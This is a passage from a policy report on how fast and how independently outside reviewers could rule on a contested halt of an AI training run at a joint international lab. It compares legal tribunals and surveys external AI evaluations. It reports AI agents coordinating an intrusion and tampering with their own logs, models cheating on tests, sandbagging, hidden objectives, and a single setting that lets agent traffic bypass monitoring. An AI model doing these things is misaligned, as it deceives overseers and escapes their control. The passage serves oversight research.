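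When a coastal state seizes a foreign ship, for example over illegal fishing, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea may require it to release the ship promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond. If the two countries can't agree on a court within ten days, the ship's home state can go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea in Hamburg, whose 21 judges are already in office. The tribunal's rules call for a hearing within 15 days of the application and a judgment within 14 days of the hearing.

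In its first case, the tribunal took 21 days, from 13 November to 4 December 1997, to order Guinea to release the tanker *Saiga* in return for a financial guarantee. Guinea held the ship until late February. The binding ruling was of limited use to the crew while Guinea still had the ship, and a state that hosts the joint lab's computers would have a similar advantage.

The judges in such a case decide only whether to release the ship and how large the bond should be, leaving the national courts to decide whether it broke the law. B could offer a similar conditional release, such as letting the run restart without internet access or code-running tools while reviewers work. These safeguards would have to prevent the harm themselves, because a bond pays for a ship that sails away but no deposit would undo the release of a dangerous model.

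Two arms-control treaties set much shorter deadlines. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection". The treaty's 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection by a three-quarters vote of all its members, with neither the accuser nor the accused voting. Otherwise, the inspection goes ahead. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reverses this default. Its council would have 96 hours to consider a request, and an inspection would need the approval of at least 30 of its 51 members.

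These are political votes on whether to collect evidence. Experts arrive only after the vote, and under the chemical weapons treaty they get at most 84 hours on site unless the inspected state agrees to more. The deadlines are largely untried, because no member demanded a challenge inspection in that treaty's first 25 years and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. The default could still work at a joint lab whose council has no technical skill. The agreement could let reviewers see the checkpoint automatically after 12 hours unless nearly all the uninvolved members objected. In a lab with five members, anyone trying to block access would have three governments to persuade.

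### Dispute boards on building sites

Large construction contracts are a rare case in which standing and ad hoc panels do the same job, so the two can be compared. The International Federation of Consulting Engineers (FIDIC) publishes standard contracts under which a board of one or three people decides disputes between the owner and the builder. The board has 84 days to decide unless the parties agree otherwise. The parties must comply with the decision at once, even if one of them plans to go to arbitration.

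Some FIDIC contracts from 1999 use a standing board, which the parties appoint at the start of the project and which visits the site regularly. Others use an ad hoc board, which the parties appoint within 28 days after one of them gives notice that it wants a ruling. Both kinds then have 84 days to rule. On paper, a standing board saves only the set-up time of up to four weeks, but its members should understand a dispute sooner because they have followed the work. FIDIC's 2017 editions made standing boards the norm and told boards to help the parties avoid disputes as well as decide them.

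Counting disputes on projects with each kind of board would not reliably show which kind works better, because the parties choose the form themselves. Owners of large, well-funded projects can more easily afford a standing board, and they may also hire better managers and write clearer contracts, which would make standing boards look better than they are. Parties may also pay for a standing board because they expect to quarrel, which would make standing boards look worse than they are.

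### Which features go with speed?

The table compares the bodies. It gives the deadline in a body's rules where that body has decided too few cases or its record is hard to summarise.

| Body | Members chosen beforehand | Staff in place | Evidence held beforehand | Question | Days to ruling | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA committee, first finding | Yes | Yes | Much of it | Is the vaccine causing clots, and is it still worth using? | 11 from first suspension | No |
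| EMA committee, second finding | Yes, with ad hoc specialists added | Yes | Much of it | Are the rare clots a side effect? | 31 from first suspension | No |
| Stockholm emergency arbitrator | No | Yes | No | Is a temporary order justified? | 5.3 on average, after referral | Yes, for a time |
| ICC emergency arbitrator | No | Yes | No | Is a temporary order justified? | 65 of 70 within 19, after referral | Yes, for a time |
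| Olympic division | Yes, on a roster | Yes | No | Does a sporting decision stand? | 1 (rule) | Yes |
| Law-of-the-sea tribunal | Yes | Yes | No | Should the ship go free on a bond? | 21 in the *Saiga* case | Yes |
| Chemical weapons council | Yes | Yes | Little | Should members block an inspection? | 0.5 (rule) | Yes |
| Test-ban council | Yes, once in force | Yes | Monitoring data | Should members approve an inspection? | 4 (rule) | Yes |
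| Standing dispute board | Yes | No | Site visits and papers | Who is right under the contract? | 84 (rule) | Yes, unless overturned |
| Ad hoc dispute board | No | No | No | Who is right under the contract? | 84 (rule), plus up to 28 to appoint | Yes, unless overturned |

A panel can rule quickly without permanent members. Stockholm appoints someone new to the case within a day and has a decision within about a week. To do this, it needs staff who respond to messages on Sundays and can appoint someone without the parties' agreement. Every body in the table that rules within a month has permanent staff. Staff alone don't make a panel fast, though, since the Montreal Protocol also has permanent staff and its committee took 50 days.

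The two kinds of emergency arbitrator are a better comparison, because both work alone, come to the case fresh, and apply roughly the same tests. Stockholm allows five days and its arbitrators take about five, while the ICC allows 15 and its arbitrators mostly take between 15 and 19. Only three of the 70 ICC orders took less than 15 days. The ICC's cases may be larger, and Stockholm's ten are a small sample, but the pattern suggests that arbitrators use whatever time they have. A joint lab that gave its panel 30 days as a precaution would probably wait about 30 days for each ruling.

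How quickly a ruling takes effect is not clearly related to whether it is binding. The vaccine committee's advice took effect in four countries within a day, while Guinea did not act on a binding order for nearly three months.

The list's ten rows are too few, and too selectively chosen, to separate the causes of fast rulings. These bodies are listed because they have short deadlines or because their members needed an answer, so slow panels with the same features would be missing. Short deadlines also tend to go with narrow questions, so the list can't show how much each contributes to speed. The number of days doesn't measure the accuracy of a ruling either.

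Only the vaccine committee gave a scientific answer to a disputed scientific question, and it started with the most evidence. Doctors in Norway, Germany and the United Kingdom reported cases independently of AstraZeneca and of one another, so no single government or company could hide the pattern from the committee. A joint lab's reviewers would have no such independent reports, and would have to find out how much they could learn from a checkpoint in the same 11 days.

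## What can reviewers learn about a frontier model in a few days?

Reviewers at the joint lab could examine only what its staff let them access, so their access would matter at least as much as their skill. In 2026 outside evaluators reviewed models at OpenAI and Anthropic several times, with access ranging from remote queries to eleven weeks of work inside the company. None of them was ruling on a halt, but they faced many of the same practical problems.

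### From queries to staff interviews

The simplest form of access is querying a finished model over the internet, as customers do. Reviewers can use it to answer one question in A and B's dispute, whether models already on sale can break into the same simulated network, but they need more access to answer the others.

| Access | Claims it can test | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to finished models | Models on sale already have this skill | Anything about the halted run |
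| Queries to checkpoints, with the model's raw reasoning | The model has the skill, and gained it since the last checkpoint | Why it gained the skill |
| Weights | The model has knowledge or aims that its answers conceal | That nothing else is hidden |
| Training data and tasks | Training taught the skill or rewarded cheating | How the model behaves on a live system |
| Logs and test files | The model used the password | Whatever staff or the model left out |
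| Live systems | The model could escape, or monitors would miss it | What happened before the reviewers came |
| Staff interviews | Someone knew the test was faulty | Facts that nobody can confirm elsewhere |

Reviewers should ask for several checkpoints, not just the latest. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn that scheming, in which a model seems to follow instructions while covertly pursuing something else, can increase during training and then become hidden (*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, 2026). The model may have learned to leave such reasoning unstated or to word it innocently, so that the final checkpoint shows no trace of it. Older checkpoints take little work to provide, because the lab can connect them in the same way as a model it sells.

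Reviewers can find some faults only with inside access. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. Changing a single setting could mislabel an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so reviewers with only documents would probably have missed it.

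Interviews can point reviewers to evidence they wouldn't have known to request. For example, an engineer might mention that a colleague complained about the simulated network a week before the test. Reviewers would still want to read the complaint itself, since staff may favour A or B.

Reviewers who have the checkpoint itself can also repeat the test often enough to trust the result. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still reasonably plausible solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For 20 attempts, p is about 14%. The previous checkpoint could therefore have failed all twenty attempts even if it gets in one time in eight, and two successes in twenty with the password removed would be weak evidence that the new checkpoint is better. After 300 failures, p falls to about 1%. The lab could use the chips freed by the halt to run 300 attempts in parallel, in roughly the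 time that one attempt takes.

### The auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) is close to a controlled test of what reviewers can find in a few days. The researchers gave a model a hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models, the systems that grade answers during training, even when those systems had silly biases. They trained it on invented documents describing 52 such biases, including one toward chocolate in recipes, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents.

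Four teams that did not know the aim then had about three days to investigate. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. Between them they used adversarial questions, searches of the training data and tools for reading the model's internal activity. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim.

This result is encouraging for a panel with full access, but only one team had restricted access, so its failure may partly reflect luck or skill. The teams also had good reason to suspect that someone had planted something. Real reviewers who found nothing in three days couldn't tell whether the model was clean or they had missed a hidden aim. The model in the experiment was far less capable than anything a joint lab would now train.

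### Six days at OpenAI

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 needed a different kind of review, because everyone already knew that harm had occurred. OpenAI's agents had secretly coordinated the attack, and some had tampered with the records of their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigation by three outsiders, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

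| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 29 July | OpenAI and the reviewers agree on terms; the first visit begins that evening | 0 |
| 31 July | The first visit ends | 2 |
| 5–6 August | Second visit, to clear up questions from a first report | 7–8 |
| 15–16 August | Third visit, to study a fuller set of transcripts | 17–18 |
| 26 August | METR publishes the final report | 28 |

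The reviewers had planned only the first visit. Their first report, written before they returned on day 7, resembles a provisional ruling, and both later visits led them to revise it substantially. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, and eventually had about 1,300. They did not learn until the third visit that a word they had taken for a project phase was an agent's name.

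OpenAI chose the dates the review covered and added one of the review's seven questions. The reviewers could ask what the agents had done and why, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked. In a contested halt, A would probably want those last two questions answered before any restart.

The reviewers also couldn't query the main model. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too. The reviewers had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI supplied more data when they asked, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. A joint lab's agreement should let reviewers load a dangerous checkpoint in a sealed environment, even though the lab might have good reason to restrict access to it.

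OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The private version had over 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the published one. According to METR, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from removals noted in the report.

Charnock and colleagues describe the limited access and the small team as serious constraints on the review. METR also acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of its decisions on drafting and redaction, though it stood by its conclusions. Reviewers at a joint lab would feel less of this pressure if the agreement made their review compulsory.

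At the joint lab's hypothetical rate of $20 million a day, waiting 28 days would cost $560 million, more than the expected loss from restarting at once. Waiting seven days, until the second visit, would cost $140 million. A and B could afford to wait for the first report but not for the published one.

### What AI agents add to a review

Three people could not have read all the evidence themselves. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 250 hours for each one and about 160 working years for all of them.

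AI agents therefore did much of the reading. OpenAI first let the reviewers process 40 million tokens a minute and later raised the limit to 400 million. At the same assumed length, one pass through the transcripts would take nearly three hours at the lower rate and 16 minutes at the higher one. The reviewers used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing, which is what half an hour of idle time would cost the joint lab, so a low limit on computing could easily cost the members more than it saved.

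The agents were fast but often unreliable. METR found their judgement significantly worse than human researchers', and people struggled to check the agents' work because the transcripts and analysis were hard to interpret. An automated search for tampered transcripts found 96 but missed several others that the reviewers came across.

Automated tests of a model's conduct can miss serious problems too. Charnock and colleagues cite Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking model that Anthropic studied in 2026. The model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic's automated alignment tests did not detect severe misalignment.

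Automation helps most when reviewers are looking for something specific and can check each result. A search for every use of an administrator's password might take minutes, and an engineer could confirm the relevant ones the same afternoon. Automation helps much less with proving that a model has no dangerous tendencies, because nobody can check what the search missed.

### Three more METR reviews

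METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, ran into the same problem as A's test. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

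Counting the attempts in which the model cheated as failures gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving those attempts out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded, partly from other test scores and the long-term trend, that the model did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. Reviewers may therefore be able to tell whether a model has reached a threshold even when they cannot measure its ability precisely.

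OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's account. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it changed no conclusions because of their review. But it warned readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed the 11 February version and a 3 March revision, 20 days later. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It also wrote that its confidence rested partly on the public having already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A half-trained checkpoint has no such record, so reviewers would have to rely more on the lab's tests.

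A third review took much longer because its question was much broader. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

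If A asked why the new checkpoint had improved so suddenly, reviewers could face a similar task. Leaving the chips idle for eleven weeks would cost about $1.5 billion, and the panel members might still have only a wide range of possible answers.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions and identify findings that depended on the redacted evidence. Outside readers can't check much of METR's reasoning.

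| Review | Time taken | Main access | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | 28 days to publication, six on site | Transcripts, messages, nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not stated | Remote use of the finished model, with raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the text |
| Opus 4.6 risk report | Versions 20 days apart | Unredacted report and other material | METR's review covered Anthropic's redactions |
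| Research speed at Anthropic | 78 days, plus a week to publication | Internal data, about 15 interviews | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), shows why the wording of a threshold matters. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. If an agreement allowed a halt at an early warning, A could be right to stop the run even if B was right that there was little immediate danger.

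Redactions don't have to weaken a panel's ruling if the members who act on it see the unredacted version. Those members might still refuse to share training secrets with each other, especially if their companies compete. Reviewers could then give every member the finding and let one cleared engineer from each inspect the evidence at the lab.

### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a laboratory with continuing access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving a team of these evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess training as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

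Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that the company could not veto their conclusions. METR's November assessment shows that a company can leave reviewers' conclusions unchanged and still withhold much of the evidence for them.

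Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI on 12 September. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors, with different tasks and terms:

- Apollo Research will send six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
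- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, using checkpoints and monitoring records. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access it requests.

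Critics objected that this was much less than Altman had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who complained that the assessors had very narrow access and could not read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad replied that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models. A spokesperson told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to more employees and that OpenAI expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

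The critics are right about the promise. Transluce, one of the four, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. But parts of the programme would be very useful in a dispute over a halt. Reviewers who could load checkpoints and read monitoring records could answer most of A and B's questions without seeing anyone's messages. They would need the messages if B alleged that A's staff had known about the password and kept quiet.

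One of Apollo Research's terms, as quoted by Mowshowitz, stops the assessors from publishing what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the assessors can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the assessors can say so. Under such a rule, managers at a joint lab could delay a ruling by not answering, so the agreement should treat silence as a refusal after, say, 24 hours.

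### How much set-up time does prior access save?

Even willing companies took weeks to let evaluators in. Anthropic announced that access had begun at least 33 days after Amodei's commitment, and OpenAI named its assessors 65 days after Altman's. Transluce published its terms on 13 November, but its access was to start only in early December, after OpenAI had approved each member of its team. These companies were building new programmes without an emergency, so an ad hoc panel might move faster, but A and B have only about 12 days.

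The Hugging Face reviewers entered OpenAI's offices on the evening of the day they agreed terms, so physical access can be quick. Most of the avoidable delay probably comes from negotiating terms and approving reviewers, and both can be done before a dispute.

Charnock and colleagues give three reasons to expect embedded evaluators to start an investigation sooner. The evaluators may already know the systems, their contracts and permissions may already be in place, and earlier work may have exposed problems with access. Nobody has yet measured the time saved, but avoiding about seven hours of idle chips a year would cover the joint lab's cost of employing six evaluators, at an assumed $1 million a year each.

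Governments have begun to require outside reviews. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to using qualified independent evaluators, and an Illinois law requires yearly audits of large developers. But reviewers couldn't learn what was in this week's test files from an evaluator's contract or last year's audit. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes making embedded evaluators one of the principles of future US legislation.

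### When a model suspects a test

Models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Charnock and colleagues cite a study of OpenAI's o3, which found that the model mentioned that it might be in a test in 2% of cases early in one stage of training and in more than 20% later. METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. A model that considers whether it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour, but reviewers can't assume that they are seeing how it ordinarily behaves.

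Models' ability to recognise tests weakens reassuring results the most. Suppose a checkpoint has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and a test flags 90% of dangerous models and no safe ones. A clean result lowers the chance of danger to about 0.5%. If half of dangerous models recognise the test and behave well, and the test flags 90% of the rest, a clean result lowers the chance only to 2.8%.

A quick test can support A's fear more firmly than B's reassurance, even when both members accept the method. If the checkpoint breaks into the network after staff have removed the password, it has the skill, whether or not it detected the test. If it fails, it may lack the skill or may be deliberately underperforming. Charnock and colleagues mention research showing that models can hide dangerous abilities during evaluations.

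In its review of Opus 4.6, METR thought the model's awareness of being tested might have weakened Anthropic's results. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this problem among the reasons testing a finished model is not enough. Reviewers can respond by reading the model's raw reasoning, examining its weights or studying transcripts of its everyday work inside the lab. Each of these takes longer than repeating a break-in test and requires access that an outsider is unlikely to have on the first day.

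METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the incidents. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, which it thinks ordinary testing before release cannot rule out.

### Three days, ten days or not yet

The estimates below count from when reviewers can see the evidence, so they exclude set-up time. They are judgements based on the auditing game and METR's reviews, because nobody has timed a review of a contested halt.

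| Question | Likely time | What reviewers need |
|---|---|---|
| Was the password in the file, and did the model use it? | Three days | Logs and the simulated network |
| How often does the model get in without it? | Three days | The checkpoint and enough chips |
| Can models on sale do the same? | Three days | The network and ordinary access to those models |
| Did other cyber skills jump as well? | Ten days | Earlier checkpoints and a wider set of tests |
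| Did training reward this kind of cheating? | Ten days, if staff help | Training tasks, scoring records, interviews |
| Is the model hiding a skill or an aim? | Ten days may reveal one but can't rule it out | Weights, training data, raw reasoning |
| Will more training make it dangerous? | Not yet | A reliable way to predict new skills |
| Is the model safe? | Not yet | A shared definition and much better tests |

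A and B disagree only about the first three questions, and reviewers can work on all three at once. They should report each answer as soon as they have it. If reviewers find from the logs on the first afternoon that the model never opened the password file, B's main objection fails, and the members can start discussing the risk while the other tests run.

Reviewers can't predict what another nine weeks of training would do, but the lab can test the model as training continues. If the members decide to restart the run, they could repeat the corrected test at every new checkpoint and agree beforehand on the success rate that would stop the run again.

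## Can reviewers be independent of the state that called the halt?

Reviewers could probably find out in three days whether the password explains the six break-ins, but their answer would end the dispute only if both governments trusted them. Each would object to a panel of the other's engineers. Both might also doubt reviewers who depend on the joint lab, because its staff built the test that B calls faulty.

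### Three kinds of independence

A reviewer can be independent of the state that called the halt, of the members that want to resume, or of the laboratory, but independence from one doesn't guarantee independence from the others. An engineer from a neutral country may hope for a job at B's largest AI company. A former employee of the joint lab may not care which government wins, but may still hesitate to report that old friends left a password in a test file.

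| How reviewers lose independence | To the halting state | To members that want to resume | To the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A vetoes names until only cautious ones remain | B and its allies outvote A on every seat | Managers write the shortlist |
| Pay | A provides most of the panel's budget | B threatens to withhold its share | The lab pays fees or gives free computing |
| Reappointment | A can block a second term | B can block a second term | Managers advise on renewals |
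| Nationality | A's citizens face pressure at home | B's citizens face the same pressure | Former staff may feel a similar loyalty |
| Future jobs | A's government is hiring | B's AI companies are hiring | The lab is hiring |
| Evidence | Only A has the intelligence behind its fears | B hosts the computers | Staff choose which logs to hand over |

Influence through future jobs is especially hard to police. Posner and Yoo (2005), in *Judicial Independence in International Tribunals*, point out that a state can influence judges without promising them anything. If it regularly finds good positions for those who ruled in its favour, other judges will notice. A joint lab could bar reviewers from working for either side for two years after a ruling, but that would put off many of the people it needs.

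Pay is easier to deal with, though changing who pays the reviewers can make them dependent on someone else. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether outside checkers are free of the organisation's money and authority, even when they work in its building. If member states pay the reviewers instead, the largest contributor gains influence over them. *Why States Create International Tribunals* (Helfer and Slaughter, 2005) gives the example of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, whose creators on the UN Security Council at first denied it the money it needed to prosecute anyone. The joint lab's members could reduce this risk by paying for several years of reviews before the first run starts.

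### Would a dependent panel work better?

Posner and Yoo doubt that states should want independent tribunals. There is no world police force to make a government obey a ruling, so the losing state complies only if it would rather accept the ruling than damage its relationship with the winner. The ruling therefore has to be one that both states can accept. Arbitrators whom two states choose for one dispute have a reason to rule that way, because they want more such work. Judges with fixed terms are freer to follow their own ideals or favour other countries' interests, and the losing state may then ignore their rulings.

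To test this, Posner and Yoo gave each tribunal one point for each of five features: states can't refuse its jurisdiction, no party has a right to a judge of its own nationality, the tribunal is permanent, its judges serve beyond a single dispute, and third parties can intervene. They compared the scores with how often states used the tribunals and how often they complied fully.

| Tribunal | Independence score | Full compliance |
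|---|---|---|
| Arbitration for one dispute | 0 | 44–94% |
| Trade panels before the WTO (GATT) | 0 | 38% |
| International Court of Justice, under a specific agreement or treaty | 2 | 72% |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | 3 | 4% |
| International Court of Justice, compulsory jurisdiction | 4 | 40% |
| European Court of Human Rights | 4 | 80% |
| European Court of Justice | 4 | 82% |
| WTO | 5 | 66% |

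They conclude that independence and effectiveness are at best unrelated, but only after discounting the two European courts and the WTO. They discount the European courts because they regard Europe as a political community that can support its courts much as a country does, and the WTO because it covers new areas of trade law, where the first complaints may have been the easiest to settle. In a smaller set of disputes, between the United States and the European Union, the WTO's advantage over GATT was no longer statistically significant once researchers allowed for those new areas.

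Helfer and Slaughter reply that these three tribunals score highest on both independence and effectiveness, and that the reasons for discounting them are unpersuasive. They also accuse Posner and Yoo of selection bias. Most tribunals that states had recently created were highly independent, and states were using them more and more.

The two rows for the International Court of Justice are weaker evidence for dependent judges than they seem. The court's judges serve nine-year terms however a case reaches them, so their need for more work can't explain the gap between 72% and 40%. Consent could explain it, since a state that agreed to a particular kind of case may feel more bound by the result. States may also agree only to cases they could accept losing. A joint lab's panel would resemble the cases in the 72% row, because the lab's members would accept review of one kind of dispute under one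 agreement.

Helfer and Slaughter argue that independent tribunals make states' promises believable. If a tribunal gives in to the states in a dispute, every member can see that its partners will escape their obligations when it suits them, and cooperation breaks down. In their example, two states quarrel over migratory fish, and a tribunal that has to please both will tend to undervalue conservation, which harms every other country that depends on the stock. A and B could reach a similar bargain over a halt. Restarting in ten days with half the chips, for example, might suit both governments while leaving people in other countries with much of the risk.

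They accept that Posner and Yoo's theory may fit disputes between two states with no wider consequences. In other cases, they think states want "constrained independence", in which no party controls the judges but the member states limit them through precise rules, appointments and budgets.

Events since 2005 give both sides some support. The WTO's Appellate Body had the top score for independence, and the United States later blocked appointments to it, which fits Posner and Yoo's warning that states will abandon tribunals they can't control. But other members set up an arbitration arrangement in its place, which suggests that many governments still wanted appeals. Helfer and Slaughter had already reported that the United States and the European Communities could in effect veto candidates for the Appellate Body. They presented this as a way of restraining judges, but control over appointments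 later ended the judges' work altogether.

### From judges to engineers

Much of the argument for keeping reviewers dependent on states is weaker for engineers than for judges. A judge can often find a reading of a treaty that both sides can tolerate, but engineers have to settle questions of fact, such as whether a model opened a password file. If they reported that it used the password in three of six break-ins because that number was an acceptable compromise, the finding would be worthless.

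The hope of more work would also do little to keep reviewers neutral. Posner and Yoo say that a tribunal needs enough business for its members to care about their reputation with both sides, but a joint lab might have only one contested halt in five years. Between disputes, its reviewers would work elsewhere in AI, quite possibly for A's government or B's companies. They would have more reason to please those employers than to please A and B equally. Fixed terms wouldn't solve this either, because they protect a judge whose salary comes from the court, while an engineer who spends two weeks a year on the panel would still depend on other employers for the rest of the year's income.

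Engineers are easier to check than judges because other people can repeat their work. If a reviewer reports that the model still gets in twice in twenty attempts without the password, A and B can each send someone to rerun the test, so a biased reviewer risks exposure within days. This protection is weaker for questions that require more judgement, such as whether the model is hiding an aim.

Posner and Yoo's point about compliance still applies, because no engineer can make A lift a halt or make B keep its chips idle. Helfer and Slaughter's advice about precise rules also applies, for example to the success rate that justifies a halt.

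### Six reviews of one maize

The European Union's disputes over genetically modified crops show what can happen when a government dislikes an independent finding. The EU authorised MON810, a maize that resists an insect pest, in 1998. A member state with new evidence of a risk to health or the environment could still ban it provisionally. Like A, the state acted first and had to justify the ban afterwards. An EU scientific committee judged the evidence at first, and a standing panel on genetically modified organisms at the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) later took over.

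The dates below for Austria come from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision concerning the provisional prohibition of the use* (2009), those for Hungary from a separate Commission document (2009), and those for Italy from the European Court of Justice's *Fidenato and Others* (2017).

| Country | Start of the period counted | Finding | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | Announces ban, 2 June 1999 | 20 July 2001 | 779 |
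| Austria | Sends last of its new material, 17 February 2004 | 8 July 2004 | 142 |
| Hungary | Announces ban, 20 January 2005 | 8 June 2005 | 139 |
| Austria | Commission asks EFSA, November 2005 | 29 March 2006 | 119–148 |
| Austria | Commission asks EFSA, 18 April 2008 | 4 December 2008 | 230 |
| Italy | Commission asks EFSA, 29 May 2013 | 24 September 2013 | 118 |

None of the six reviews found new evidence that would justify a ban. The European Commission's *Freedom for Member States to decide on the cultivation of genetically modified* (2010) reports the same result for every national ban on growing modified crops that ministers had refused to lift. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers on EU's policies on GMOs* (2015), no state that used the safeguard clause had ever been able to put forward new evidence. The Commission wasn't neutral, because it had proposed lifting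 the bans.

EFSA's quickest answer took 118 days. A halt that long would cost the joint lab almost $2.4 billion in idle chips, though nobody had needed EFSA's answer within days.

Austria was still banning cultivation in 2010, after four unfavourable findings. Lifting a ban required a further decision, and national ministers voted down the Commission's proposals in June 2005, December 2006, February 2007 and March 2009. The first vote concerned eight bans in five countries (European Commission, 2005). DW's *Food Fight* (2009) reported that only Britain, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden supported making Austria and Hungary accept the maize in 2009.

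Austria's ban on importing and processing the maize did end. The Commission proposed lifting only that part of the ban, and in October 2007 ministers failed to reach the required majority for or against the proposal. That left the decision to the Commission, which on 7 May 2008 ordered Austria to end this part of the ban within 20 days. Austria complied on the twentieth day. EFSA's finding had covered both cultivation and imports, so the voting rule seems to explain why the outcomes differed, although governments may also have cared less about imports than about what grew in their own fields.

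Italy's ban benefited from the Commission's inaction. Italy asked for emergency measures in April 2013, and the Commission replied in May that it saw no urgency but would consult EFSA. Italy imposed its own ban in July, ten weeks before EFSA answered. The Commission told the responsible committee about the ban but never gave it a draft decision to end, change or extend it. The European Court of Justice noted that a state's interim measures may remain until EU measures replace them. If a joint lab copied this rule, state A could keep the run stopped as long as nobody put the panel's finding to a vote.

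Many governments had reasons for their bans that no risk assessment could answer. The European Commission lists nature conservation, the demand for food free of modified crops, and the difficulty of keeping modified and ordinary crops apart. EFSA found that some of Italy's concerns were about keeping crops apart and therefore outside its remit. Greens/EFA's *10th anniversary of the EFSA*, a statement from a group in the European Parliament, argued that even the best risk assessment should never impose unwanted products on citizens. In 2015 the EU changed the law so that states could ban cultivation for reasons such as land use or economic effects, without having to claim a new danger.

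Some governments also doubted the science, and ministers complained in 2006 that the assessments took too little account of regional differences in farming and ecology. Austria then collected evidence on those differences but failed to persuade EFSA. EFSA was partly defending its own work, like two of the experts in the WTO's hormones dispute, since it told Italy that earlier opinions had already dealt with Italy's health and environmental concerns.

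By contrast, most governments that had paused AstraZeneca's vaccine quickly followed the European Medicines Agency's finding, probably because they had been unsure of the facts and wanted to restart if it was safe. An independent finding may well change A's mind if A is worried only about the break-in test. But if A really wants to slow down B's companies, even a flawless finding probably won't change its mind, and only a rule that ends the halt will help.

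### How many reviewers have no ties?

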